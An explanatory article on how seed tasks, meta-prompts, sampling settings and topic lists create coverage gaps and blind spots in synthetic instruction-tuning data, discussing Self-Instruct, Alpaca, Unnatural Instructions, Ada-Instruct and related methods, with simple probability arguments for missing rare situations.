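# How seed tasks, meta-prompts, personas and taxonomies leave gaps in synthetic instruction data

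## How a few examples become a training set

Synthetic instruction data is training material for language models in which a model has written the requests, the answers, or both. Developers use it for instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a program that continues text into one that does what a user asks. They usually start with a few examples, a short fixed prompt, and sometimes a list of imagined users or topics. A model then generates tens of thousands of requests or more from this material. The starting material shapes both what the finished dataset contains and what it lacks, though the gaps are harder to see.

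### From continuing text to following instructions

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A pretrained model that receives a question may well produce more questions instead of an answer, since lists of questions are common on the web.

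Instruction tuning trains a model on examples that each pair an instruction with a good response, making that response more likely when the instruction appears. In a typical example from *LAB* (Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2024), the instruction is to summarise a news article in two lines, the article follows, and the model learns to produce the summary supplied with it.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues introduced the term "instruction tuning" in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They used templates to rephrase more than 60 existing language-processing datasets as instructions, then trained a 137-billion-parameter model on the mixture. When tested on types of task kept out of its training data, the model beat GPT-3, OpenAI's larger 2020 model, on 20 of 25 datasets. This transfer to unseen tasks is a large part of why instruction tuning is worthwhile. It also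 complicates any talk of gaps, because a model may do well at a task that is missing from its training data.

### Why models write the instructions

To train InstructGPT, an early and influential instruction-tuned model, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Most of the prompts in the project came from customers using OpenAI's models. When the team instead trained GPT-3 on public research datasets, it did slightly worse on customers' prompts than a model trained on the contractors' answers.

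A university laboratory has no such stream of customers. Sudalairaj and colleagues add that instruction data written by people is costly even through crowdsourcing, and that companies which own some tend to guard it closely. *WizardLM* (2023) makes a further complaint, that human-written instructions lean towards the easy end because annotators tire and few of them are experts. (The evidence there comes from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, so it bears on what users ask more than on tired annotators.)

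Variety has been part of the case for synthetic instructions from the start. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) objected that people who write instruction data mostly produce tasks already popular in language-processing research, and so don't cover the full range of things one might ask. In *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026) extend this case to specialised fields where real examples are scarce or private, and to rare cases that developers would otherwise discover only after a model had failed on them in use.

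The *teacher model* writes the synthetic instructions, the answers or both, and the *student model* trains on them. A *seed task* is an example, usually written by a person, for the teacher to imitate. The *meta-prompt* is the fixed text containing the teacher's directions for writing new instructions. (Davidson and colleagues use "meta prompt" more narrowly, for the request behind a single data point.) A *filter* is a rule or model that discards some of the output before training.

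The teacher and student may be the same model. Yan, in *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning*, calls this self-improvement and contrasts it with distillation, in which a stronger teacher trains a weaker student. Self-improvement avoids dependence on another company's model, but its results depend on the model's initial abilities, and it can amplify the model's errors.

### Self-Instruct, step by step

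Wang and colleagues published Self-Instruct in December 2022. Their teacher was GPT-3 in its plain pretrained form, and their student was GPT-3 again.

Self-Instruct began with 175 seed tasks, which its authors and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote without reference to existing datasets. Each task consists of an instruction and one *instance*, which is an input with the right output. Some tasks need no input. One seed task, which Yan reprints, is a request for an egg-free breakfast with protein and roughly 700 to 1,000 calories. Another is to explain how the pairs "Night : Day" and "Right : Left" are related. The seed tasks went into a pool.

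**Writing new instructions.** For each request to the teacher, the program draws eight instructions from the pool. The meta-prompt opens with the line "Come up with a series of tasks:", lists the eight instructions as Task 1 to Task 8, and ends with "Task 9:" left blank. GPT-3 continues the list, and the program cuts it off before Task 16 at the latest, so one request yields at most seven new instructions. In the first round, all eight examples are seed tasks. After that, six come from the human-written seeds and two from instructions that the teacher wrote earlier, included to promote diversity. Because this proportion is fixed, three quarters of the examples in every later request come from the same 175 seeds, even when the pool holds tens of thousands of generated instructions.

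GPT-3 next identifies which of the new instructions describe classification tasks, whose answers come from a small set of labels such as "positive" and "negative". The prompt for this step includes 31 worked examples, 12 of classification tasks and 19 of other kinds.

For tasks other than classification, the teacher writes an input first and then the output. When Wang and colleagues tried this order on classification tasks, the inputs clustered on one label. For example, an instruction to detect grammatical errors usually produced sentences without any. They therefore had the teacher list the possible labels first and then write an input to fit each one. The step that sorts classification tasks from the rest exists to repair this small coverage gap, which the designers happened to notice.

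The filter adds a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L scores overlap in wording from 0 to 1. It finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, skipping words that differ, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a poem about the moon" share five of their six words in order, which gives 0.83, so the filter would reject the second. "Write a story about the moon" shares only four with the first, which gives 0.67, so the filter could add it. The score doesn't measure meaning, so two instructions for the same task can both pass if they are worded differently.

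Other rules are cruder. The program drops instructions that are too long or too short, or that contain words such as "image", "picture" or "graph", since GPT-3 handled only text. It also removes duplicate instances, instances that give different outputs for the same input, and instances whose output only repeats the input.

Accepted instructions go into the pool, where they can serve as examples in later requests. After generation ended, the authors trained GPT-3 on the collected instances, with the instruction and input as the prompt and the output as the text to produce.

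### What came out

The run produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 for every seed task, and 82,439 instances. OpenAI charged around $600 for generating them. Instructions average 16 words and outputs average 19. Classification tasks account for 11,584 of the instructions.

To check quality, one of the authors read 200 randomly chosen instructions with one instance each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the output was correct and acceptable in 58%. Only 54% met all three criteria. Wang and colleagues print some of the failures, including one in which GPT-3 responded to the question "What is your salary?" with a fragment of Python code.

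Training on this material still improved GPT-3. On 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of research tasks, the model's answers scored 39.9 for overlap with the reference answers (ROUGE-L again, now out of 100). GPT-3 had scored 6.8 before this training, and the first version of InstructGPT scored 40.8. Part of the gain came from reducing GPT-3's tendency to repeat itself and run on without stopping. Wang and colleagues suggest that even wrong instances helped because most had the right format or were partly right.

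They also wrote 252 new instructions modelled on everyday uses such as email and social media, and two of the authors rated the answers. On this test, the trained model came within five percentage points of the first InstructGPT. That result calls for some caution as evidence of breadth, because members of the same small group wrote both the seed tasks and the test. By the authors' own measurement, the seeds are also more similar to this test (0.34 on average) than to Super-NaturalInstructions (0.21). If nobody in the group thought of a kind of request, it would be missing from both the seed tasks and the test.

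Performance on the 252 instructions almost levelled off once the training set reached 16,000 generated instructions, less than a third of the total. The later instructions may have mostly repeated situations from the earlier ones, but the experiment varied only the amount of data, so it cannot show whether repetition was the cause. Keeping the instructions and inputs but having a later version of InstructGPT write better outputs raised performance by 10%.

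### The warning in the original paper

Wang and colleagues identify the likely weakness of Self-Instruct. Language models do best on what is frequent in their pretraining text and gain least on what is rare, the tail of the distribution. They write that it "would not be surprising" if most of the gains from Self-Instruct went to tasks that are frequent in that text, and the trained model might then be brittle on uncommon or creative instructions. They did not test this conjecture, but it is plausible because the teacher model continues a list of tasks with text that is probable given its pretraining. They also worry that the loop could amplify social biases, because generated tasks become examples for further tasks.

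Sudalairaj and colleagues blame the random draw of examples. They argue that eight unrelated tasks amount to an average of the seed pool and don't direct the teacher to any particular subject, so it produces more of what it already tends to produce and neglects the long tail of interesting tasks. They support this with a schematic drawing of the distributions rather than a measurement, so it is a hypothesis about the mechanism.

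### How later methods changed the recipe

Each of the best-known successors altered a different part of the procedure.

- Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, kept the 175 seed tasks but used a stronger teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, to write 52,000 items for a small student, Meta's LLaMA 7B, with a new meta-prompt that Stanford released alongside the code and that sets out explicit requirements.
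- Evol-Instruct, the method of *WizardLM*, takes Alpaca's instructions as its starting point and has a model rewrite them over four rounds, mostly into harder versions, until there are 250,000.
- Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, vary the output with personas, short descriptions of imagined users, of which they derived a billion from web data.
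- Sudalairaj and colleagues replace the random draw with a taxonomy, a tree of topics and skills, and have the teacher write questions for one of its lowest entries, or leaves, at a time.

Self-Instruct and Alpaca are easy to confuse. In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 learned from its own output, so there was no second model to supply the kinds of instructions it would not generate. In Alpaca, a stronger proprietary model supplied all the data for a smaller open one. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mistakenly credits Self-Instruct with demonstrating Alpaca's approach.

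Developers still use this approach in 2026, but the models that write the instructions are now far stronger than GPT-3, so its error rates are of historical interest. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic instructions as a regular part of the training that follows pretraining, and the NVIDIA software it presents has helped to build data for the company's Nemotron models. For *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of Romanian-language models, the developers extracted subjects from Romanian web pages, expanded them, and had a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, write both the user's request and the reply. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) still uses a plain few-shot prompt as a baseline, which presents a handful of examples and requests new instructions "similar in style but not duplicates of the demonstrations".

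The most elaborate descendant of Self-Instruct is Agentic Self-Instruct, the method introduced in *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, an AI agent has a teacher model write a question from a computer science paper, tests the question on a weak model and a strong one, and sends it back for revision until the strong model does well and the weak one does poorly. An accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average, and most rejected drafts were too easy. This filter is far more demanding than a word-overlap score, but it selects for difficulty, so the range of subjects still depends on the roughly 10,000 papers the developers supplied.

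## What it means for a situation to be covered

A gap is a mismatch between the data and the situations the student model will have to handle, so nobody can find one by looking at the data alone. Ten thousand computer science papers are plenty of material for training a computer science tutor but nearly useless for training a pharmacist's assistant.

### Situations, gaps and blind spots

A *situation* is a kind of case the student may meet. Its description can include the topic, the task, the user, the form of the interaction and the stakes. The description can be as broad as "someone asks about ibuprofen" or as specific as "a frightened parent, writing in Polish, asks over several messages whether a toddler who swallowed six ibuprofen tablets needs an ambulance".

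The *reference distribution* is the set of situations used to judge the data, each weighted by its importance. *Coverage* is the share of that set that appears in the training data. If all the weights are equal, coverage depends only on how many situations appear. Otherwise, missing a situation with a large weight lowers coverage more than missing one with a small weight. A *coverage gap* is a situation in the reference distribution that is absent or nearly absent from the data, and a *blind spot* is a coverage gap that the pipeline's designers don't know about.

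In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) set a numerical threshold for coverage in tables of records, such as criminal records with columns for age, sex and race. They count the records that match a combination of values and call the combination uncovered if the count falls below the threshold. They use "coverage" to mean this count, not a share. Their rule of thumb, borrowed from statistics, is about 30 records. There is no particular reason to expect the same figure to hold for a language model, which has already learned a great deal in pretraining, but any measurement of gaps needs a threshold of this kind.

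In the same work, Asudeh and colleagues keep the list of gaps readable by including only the broadest uncovered combinations and leaving out the narrower ones that follow from them. For example, if a dataset contains nothing in Polish, it also contains nothing in Polish about ibuprofen, and nothing in Polish from parents about ibuprofen, so they would list only the absence of Polish.

One of their examples is a blind spot in the strict sense. Nikon sold a camera that warned photographers when someone in the picture had blinked. The training data held too few East Asian faces, and the software classified many open eyes as closed. Asudeh and colleagues attribute such cases to developers acquiring a dataset without noticing what it lacked, rather than drawing a bad sample from a good database.

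### Diversity, quality and difficulty

Developers often report that a synthetic dataset is diverse, but this doesn't establish coverage. Diversity is how much the items differ from one another, and one can measure it without knowing what the dataset ought to contain. *SynAE* (2026), a framework for judging synthetic tests of tool-using AI agents, uses two diversity scores. The Vendi Score rises as items become less alike, and reaches its maximum, the number of items, when no two have anything in common. Attribute Diversity is the entropy of combinations of features that the user has picked, such as the city in a travel request. It is high when the items spread evenly over many combinations. A pharmacy dataset could score well on both without containing a single poisoning if nobody had listed poisoning as a feature.

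Some researchers measure diversity but call it "coverage." In *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) place instructions on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together, and divide the map into a 200 by 200 grid. They define coverage as the logarithm of the number of occupied cells. Their dataset scores 5.02 on a related measure of how evenly instructions are spread, and Alpaca scores 4.37, so it is fair to conclude that their instructions are more spread out. But an empty cell might represent a subject the dataset overlooks or nothing anyone would ask about, and we can't tell which from the map.

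Quality is a property of each item and depends on whether the request makes sense and the answer is right. If a dataset has two hundred questions about poisoning, all answered wrongly, it has no coverage gap there, but a student model trained on it would be dangerous. The finding that 54% of sampled Self-Instruct items were sound in every respect doesn't show which tasks were missing.

Difficulty is harder to separate from coverage. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that one could classify rare cases equally well under diversity or complexity. The definition of a situation offers a workable way to decide. If the reference distribution lists the hard version of a task separately (for example, an overdose of two drugs that interact), its absence from a dataset is a gap. If it lists only "overdose", a dataset of easy overdose questions is complete but too easy. Experiments can also distinguish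 coverage from difficulty. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) found that the amount of data needed to train classifiers that monitor language models depended mostly on how well one kind of conversation could substitute for another.

### Impossible and merely rare

A situation can be missing because the pipeline cannot produce it, or because the pipeline produces it too seldom. Let *p* be the probability that one generated item shows the situation. If the items are independent, the chance that none of *N* items shows it is

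(1 − *p*)^*N*.

Self-Instruct contains 52,445 instructions. If a situation turns up once in 100,000 items, the chance that it is absent from the dataset is 0.99999 to the power 52,445, or about 59%. The developers would need about 300,000 items to bring that chance down to 5%, and three million to expect 30 examples. If the probability that an item contains the situation is zero, the situation will be absent however many items they generate.

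A situation that occurs once in 100,000 examples can still matter, because deployed models answer billions of queries a day. If it is equally rare among real users, it comes up 10,000 times in every billion queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this volume to explain why test sets of a few hundred or a few thousand queries miss failures.

The independence assumption is false for Self-Instruct because accepted instructions serve as examples for later ones and the filter rejects near copies, so *p* changes during the run. If one poisoning question makes others more likely, they will cluster. More runs will then contain none for the same average number per run, which makes 59% too low.

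The formula extends to the whole dataset. In *The Missing Mass Problem*, Berend and Kontorovich (2011) study the total probability of everything a sample has missed. Its expected value is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)^*N* over all the possibilities, which shrinks to zero as the sample grows because the same distribution supplies the samples and sets the weights. With synthetic data, the pipeline supplies the samples, but the reference distribution sets the weights. If *q* is the weight of a situation, the expected uncovered share is the sum of *q*(1 − *p*)^*N*, which shrinks only to the total weight of the situations with *p* = 0. If those carry a tenth of the weight, coverage stops at 90% however long the teacher runs.

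When a situation has exactly zero probability of appearing in the data, the cause is usually a rule in the pipeline rather than the teacher model, which gives almost any text some tiny probability. Self-Instruct stores each item as an instruction, at most one input and one output, so it cannot produce a conversation in which the user asks a second question. Its filter also drops any instruction containing the word "image". For a developer with a fixed budget, a probability of one in a trillion is as bad as zero, but the remedy may differ. A small change to the sampling can raise a tiny probability, whereas a zero stays until someone changes the rule.

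*Qwen-Scope* (2026) gives a practical example of the merely rare case. It measured coverage as the share of a model's safety-related internal features that a dataset activated. Sampling from an existing safety corpus raised coverage more and more slowly, because the remaining features were increasingly rare. Synthetic generation that didn't target specific features also left a substantial share uncovered. Generation that targeted individual features reached 99.74% coverage on the same budget.

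### How dimensions multiply

Gaps are hard to avoid because situations vary in many respects at once. Suppose a developer distinguishes 50 topics, 20 tasks, 20 kinds of user, 3 lengths of conversation, 4 arrangements of tools, 10 languages and 3 levels of stakes. Each list is short, but together they produce 7.2 million combinations. A dataset the size of Self-Instruct's would cover 0.7% of them, even if no two items shared a combination.

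Davidson and colleagues state the constraint as a ratio of samples to combinations. Their system, Simula, draws its combinations from topic trees that a model has written. With 200 combinations and a budget of 100 samples, coverage can be at most 100/200, or one half. Reaching that limit takes planning, because picking combinations at random, with repeats allowed, gives an expected coverage of 1 − (1 − 1/200)^100, or about 39%. With 800 samples, a planner can give every combination four items, while random picking still misses three or four combinations on average. A repeated pick can add variety within a combination, but not if it yields the same prompt and output. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) includes a proof that such a duplicate contributes zero information in its model of training signals.

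Even two dimensions can produce more combinations than a large sample can cover. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wanted requests that force a model to choose between two values, such as following the task and serving the business. They sampled 150,000 pairs from a list of 3,307 values, which is fewer than 3% of the about 5.5 million possible pairs.

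Software testers have long faced this problem, and they accept less than full coverage. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the share of valid combinations of *t* values that occur in the data. With *t* = 2, the seven lists above give only 4,333 pairs, and each instruction contains 21 of them, so 52,445 well-chosen instructions could cover every pair many times over. However, a dataset can pair Polish with poisoning, poisoning with parents, and parents with Polish without ever combining all three in one instruction. The student may still handle the missing combination if its training generalises far enough, but counting combinations can't show whether it will.

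### Coverage of what?

All of these calculations took a list of situations for granted, and none can be done without one. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a request for "a dataset of stories about cats". Nobody can describe every dataset that would fit the request, so nobody can compute what fraction of the possibilities a given one represents. European law similarly ties completeness to a purpose. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, requires the data for high-risk systems to be, as far as possible, "complete in view of the intended purpose", and requires providers to identify relevant data gaps.

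For a general assistant the purpose is vague, and there are at least three places to look for a list.

**What users ask.** Usage logs contain real requests in their real proportions, so they also provide the weights. But a log covers only one product and the people who already use it. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which is regularly updated data on how people use ChatGPT, leaves out enterprise accounts and the coding product Codex, and OpenAI warns that it therefore probably underrepresents business and technical uses. Weighting by frequency also gives almost no weight to a situation that arises once in a million messages, even if someone's life depends on the answer.

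Coverage can be defined by what a field of knowledge contains, as listed in a syllabus or a tree of topics. Such a list includes matters that no user has yet raised, which is an advantage for a new product. But it doesn't include weights, so someone has to decide whether drug interactions count for more than the history of aspirin. It also leaves out who is asking, so a panicked parent and a student revising for an exam fall under the same entry.

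**What a behaviour specification governs.** Some developers publish rules for how their models should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents cover grave cases whether or not they are common, and they also set a standard for the answer. But they consist mostly of principles, which somebody must turn into situations. *SpecEval* (2025) uses a model to expand each statement into a few scenarios and then into prompts, and people check a small sample of the prompts. Any scenario the model misses is also missing from the reference, so the reference can't reveal the same gap in a dataset.

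Specifications are themselves incomplete. Zhang and colleagues ran five OpenAI models on their value conflicts and had three models, including one of the five, judge the answers against the Model Spec. The judges faulted all five answers on 1.1% of randomly chosen conflicts and on 5.1% of the conflicts where the five models disagreed most. When Zhang and colleagues read such high-disagreement cases, they found principles that contradict each other or allow several readings. The judges agreed with one another only moderately, so the exact rates deserve little weight, but readers can check the contradictions in the Model Spec itself. A dataset built to match the document would contain the same contradictions.

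For a general assistant, no single candidate is enough, so the most defensible reference takes situations from all three and weights them by how often they arise and how much harm a bad answer does. This takes a lot of judgement, and two competent teams will get different coverage figures for the same data. There is still a reason to err on the side of a long list. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes matching a population's density, meaning its proportions, from covering its support, meaning everything that occurs in it at all. Matching proportions is insensitive to rare users with extreme behaviour, who, according to the paper, cause many of the critical failures. A developer who has the full range can also resample it later to fit any proportions, but can't use resampling to add missing cases.

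### Hard cases

A varied dataset can still have gaps. When Davidson and colleagues compared real datasets with synthetic ones, the real ones were sometimes more varied, measured by average distance in meaning between items, but they almost always covered less of the topic trees. The comparison favored the synthetic data, because Simula had generated it from the same trees used to measure coverage. With a different reference list, the real data might have had better coverage than the synthetic data.

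A dataset can match user traffic closely and still lack a rare emergency. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a representative sample of 52,445 messages would contain about five. Suppose that one in a hundred such messages is in Polish. The chance that the sample contains no Polish ones is then about 95%. That dataset would match traffic almost perfectly, because the missing messages make up only about one in a million, but it would have a serious gap when judged against the Model Spec, which includes guidance on responding to possible delusion or mania. OpenAI has the same problem in testing. Because these conversations are so rare, it supplements its measurements of real use with sets of deliberately difficult conversations.

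Some omissions are deliberate. Asudeh and colleagues have a human expert strike out unrealistic combinations, such as a teenager with a graduate degree. These are then no longer in the reference distribution, so their absence is not a gap. Simula similarly groups its topics so that it will not generate a horror novel for toddlers. That is reasonable for a publisher's catalogue, but a chatbot's users can ask for one, perhaps as a joke, and the student then needs a sensible reply. For a chatbot, the omission is therefore a gap, though not a blind spot, because the designers know about it.

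A dataset's purpose can also change after it is finished. Du and colleagues tell their teacher model not to write questions about video, audio or images, which does no harm as long as the student model handles only text. If another team uses the dataset to train a model that processes images, the omission becomes a gap, and it is also a blind spot if that team has not read the prompt.

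## Seed tasks and what they let in

Sudalairaj and colleagues argue against random draws because the teacher imitates its examples, and a random draw gives it only an average of the pool. With nothing in particular to imitate, they argue, the teacher falls back on its "dominant modes", the kinds of output it produces most often.

To the extent that a teacher imitates the seeds, the dataset lacks what the seed pool lacks, and a developer can find those gaps by reading the seeds. Reading the seeds won't reveal the gaps that arise when the teacher falls back on its usual output, so it matters how much evidence there is for each step.

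### How closely a teacher copies its examples

*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) provides the best measurement of imitation. Its teacher model was text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. Each prompt gave it three examples, and it wrote a fourth. All 68,478 items came from 15 seeds, arranged in five fixed sets of three and taken from the academic tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions. Each example had a field for constraints on the answer, such as a requirement to reply "True" or "False", and the field read "None" if there weren't any.

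Honovich and colleagues then generated 2,000 items from each set separately. In one set, two of the three examples had no constraints, and 1,376 of the new items (69%) had none. In each of the other four sets, at most one example lacked constraints, and between 28 and 880 of the new items lacked them. The teacher was clearly copying this feature, but only roughly, since 880 items is 44% and at most a third of the examples in the prompt lacked constraints.

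It also copied the academic style. Honovich and colleagues had a model paraphrase the instructions in looser language and added the paraphrases to the training data. The student's score rose by 12.1 points on the original version of BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks, but fell from 51.9 to 49.3 on Super-NaturalInstructions itself. The underlying tasks hadn't changed, so they suggest that the student had come to rely on the seeds' format. Extra data could account for some of the gain, but on another benchmark, LMentry, paraphrases helped even when the training sets were the same size.

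The teacher copied the subjects much less closely. Honovich and colleagues sorted 200 items by hand and found 117 types of task, some as specific as identifying a recipe from a list of ingredients. Fifteen seeds can belong to at most 15 types, so most of these were new. Only one item belonged to each of 85 types, which gives a chance of about 85/200, or 43%, that the next item would be of a type not yet seen, by a standard statistical estimate (Good–Turing).

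The 15 seed examples produced a lot of variety, but the ten most common types were all exercises of the kind found in tests and research datasets, such as question answering, sentiment analysis, arithmetic and fact verification. None was a request for advice. The seeds seem to have determined the kind of task while leaving the topic fairly open.

The evidence of imitation is weaker for Self-Instruct. Wang and colleagues say that including coding tasks among the seeds makes the teacher more likely to write coding tasks. This is very plausible, but they didn't measure it.

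### What a random draw shows the teacher

Self-Instruct drew its seeds at random, so it neglected none of them. After the first round, each request contained six of the 175 seeds, so a given seed appeared in 6/175, or 3.4%, of requests. One request yielded at most seven instructions, so the 52,445 instructions took at least 7,493 requests, and each seed appeared in roughly 257 of them or more.

But Sudalairaj and colleagues are right that random draws lack focus, because requests rarely contained several seeds on the same subject. Suppose ten of the 175 seeds were about medicine. A request would contain two or more of them only about 4% of the time, and six of them about six times in a billion. The teacher would regularly receive medical tasks, but almost never a prompt devoted to medicine.

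"Average" is a looser description that fits the whole run better than any single prompt, because each prompt samples only six seeds. Of the 175 seeds, 25 are classification tasks, so a prompt contains 0.86 of them on average. About 39% of prompts contain none, and about 4% contain three or more. If the teacher imitates each prompt, its output should vary in the same way.

The argument also depends on the claim that a mixed prompt makes the teacher produce fewer rare tasks than a focused prompt would. Sudalairaj and colleagues support this claim with a sketch. One could test it by giving the same teacher the same seeds, mixed in one run and grouped by subject in the other, and counting the kinds of task it produces. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) does group seeds by subject, but it does so to improve quality, because combining a storytelling task with a coding task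 can produce an unnatural instruction. Its experiments vary how the model plans a new instruction, so they don't show how grouping affects the range of tasks.

### Departing from the seeds

Self-Instruct's output does not simply copy the seed mix, if the figures are taken at face value. Classification tasks make up 14.3% of the seeds but 22.1% of the generated instructions. Each later request includes two generated examples, but these explain little of the rise. Even if those two examples had the final mix, only about 16% of the examples in a request would be classification tasks.

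The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Wang and colleagues labelled the seed tasks themselves, while GPT-3 labelled the generated ones. If GPT-3 wrongly labelled one in eleven of the non-classification tasks as classification, that would account for the whole difference. Even a real rise wouldn't show that GPT-3 was reverting to what it usually writes, because we don't know how often it writes classification tasks without examples.

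Wang and colleagues also used ROUGE-L to compare each generated instruction with the seed closest to it in wording, and found that a decent number had little overlap. This is good evidence that GPT-3 did more than reword the seeds, but poor evidence of wide coverage, for three reasons.

- The filter had already rejected any instruction scoring 0.7 or more against anything in the pool, seeds included, so close matches could not appear in the results.
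- ROUGE-L compares words. "Give me a recipe for a vegan dinner" and "What can I cook tonight without using any animal products?" have no words in common and score zero, although they describe the same situation.
- An instruction can be far from every seed and still be close to thousands of other generated instructions. Fifty thousand instructions could all differ from the seeds and deal with a handful of subjects.

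Self-Instruct shows signs of such bunching. A parser found a main verb with a direct object, as in "write a story", in 26,559 of the instructions. Wang and colleagues paired the 20 most common verbs with the four most common objects of each. These combinations, at most 80 of them, account for 14% of the whole dataset and more than a quarter of the instructions with that structure. Some bunching is natural, since real users also ask for a lot of writing. We can't tell from this figure which requests are missing, but it shows that a dataset can overlap little with its seeds and still contain a good deal of repetition.

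### Falling back on common outputs

Self-Instruct produces common outputs partly because of a sampling setting that is unrelated to its seed tasks. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the "top-p" setting limits which of them the program may choose. Wang and colleagues set top-p to 0.5 when generating instructions, so at each step the program considered only the most likely tokens that together held half of the probability. Honovich and colleagues used 0.99, which excludes only very unlikely tokens.

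A setting of 0.5 favours common outputs whatever the examples are. Wang and colleagues partly offset this with a penalty on tokens that had already appeared, which discourages repetition within one request. Still, if the Self-Instruct data neglects the long tail, this setting is as plausible a cause as the random draw, and Sudalairaj and colleagues don't distinguish between the two.

*Ada-Instruct* (Cui and Wang, 2023) gives stronger evidence that teacher models fall back on their defaults. It gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct ten example problems and had it write more. For HumanEval, a programming test, the model never produced an instruction longer than 100 tokens, even though the examples included long ones. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it never exceeded 60 tokens. Both sets contain longer problems. Adding a line to the prompt asking for harder problems didn't remove the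 length limit. GPT-4o wrote longer programming problems on average, but it also stayed under 100 tokens.

Cui and Wang then trained an open model on the same ten examples, stopping early so that it wouldn't memorise them, and sampled new instructions from it. These matched the real problems in length. On a two-dimensional map of meaning, they spread well beyond the ten examples and over the region the real problems occupied.

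So the long problems were missing even though the seeds contained them, and checking the ten seeds would not have revealed the gap. The comparison is imperfect because Cui and Wang changed the model as well as the method, using Code LLaMA for the programming tasks. But Code LLaMA was the weaker model, so general ability is unlikely to explain the difference.

Leaving out long instructions lowered the student's HumanEval score by about 3 points. Cui and Wang trained one student on 5,000 instructions of all lengths, which solved 61.0% of the problems, and another on 5,000 instructions shorter than 90 tokens, which solved 57.9%. In the main experiment, with 10,000 instructions each, the student trained on Ada-Instruct data solved 65.2% and the one trained on Self-Instruct data solved 47.0%. That 18-point gap is too large for length alone to explain, so the Self-Instruct data was probably deficient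 in other ways too.

Other teachers don't always shorten their instructions. In *SeRL* (2025), a method for training a model on problems it generates itself, the generated mathematics problems were about as long as the seeds and as the training problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. The effect may depend on the teacher or on the kind of problem. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the exact 100-token ceiling is probably out of date, but the result still shows that a teacher can fail to reproduce a feature plainly present in its examples.

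### Changing the pool

If seeds limit coverage, a larger or more varied pool should help. Du and colleagues assert that the choice of seeds largely determines the diversity and quality of the resulting data, but they call the interaction between seeds and later rewriting underexplored. Larger pools mostly do better in the experiments, though none isolates the effect of coverage.

*OpenCodeInstruct* (2025), which presents a large dataset of synthetic programming tasks, compares two seed pools. One is Tiger-Leetcode, a small collection of algorithmic questions used to generate 2.5 million items, and the other is TACO, a larger collection. Models trained on the items generated from TACO did substantially better. The two collections differ in both content and size, so either difference could explain the result.

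When Cui and Wang raised the number of seeds for GSM8K from ten to 200, the student model's score improved. With 200 seeds, the score also kept rising as they generated more instructions. But all the seeds came from the same set of school mathematics problems, so these results are evidence only about covering one narrow field more thoroughly.

In *Unnatural Instructions*, by contrast, Honovich and colleagues conclude that their method is largely robust to the choice of seed examples. Four of their five seed sets produced students that scored between 46.0 and 46.9, and the set with mostly unconstrained examples gave 41.9. Mixing data from all five gave 46.1, no better than a typical single set. But they tested the students on Super-NaturalInstructions, the collection that supplied every seed, so the scores would not have reflected any new kinds of request that seeds from elsewhere might have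 let in.

Yu and colleagues kept the seed pool fixed and changed how the model uses it. Their seeds for general instructions were about 4,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, sorted into eight categories. The model receives two seeds from one category, lists what they have in common, plans a similar new request, and then writes it. Student models trained on the results averaged 53.9 on two tests of instruction following, compared with 47.4 for the ordinary Self-Instruct prompt. Telling the model only to reason before writing gave 46.6, so the gain depended on the more detailed procedure.

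On mathematics and science questions, planning raised the average score from 49.5 to 53.4 when the same model supplied the answers in both cases. This shows that the questions improved, but not that they covered a wider range. The prompt tells the model to stay close to the seeds, and a plan built from what two seeds share could even narrow the range. Planning produces better data from a good seed pool, but it gives the model no reason to write about situations missing from that pool.

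### A teacher without seeds

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses no seed examples or topic list. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show whose turn it is. Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3 only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model continued the text by writing a user's request. In a second step, it answered that request. Repeating this with random sampling produced three million conversations from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and one million from the 70-billion version.

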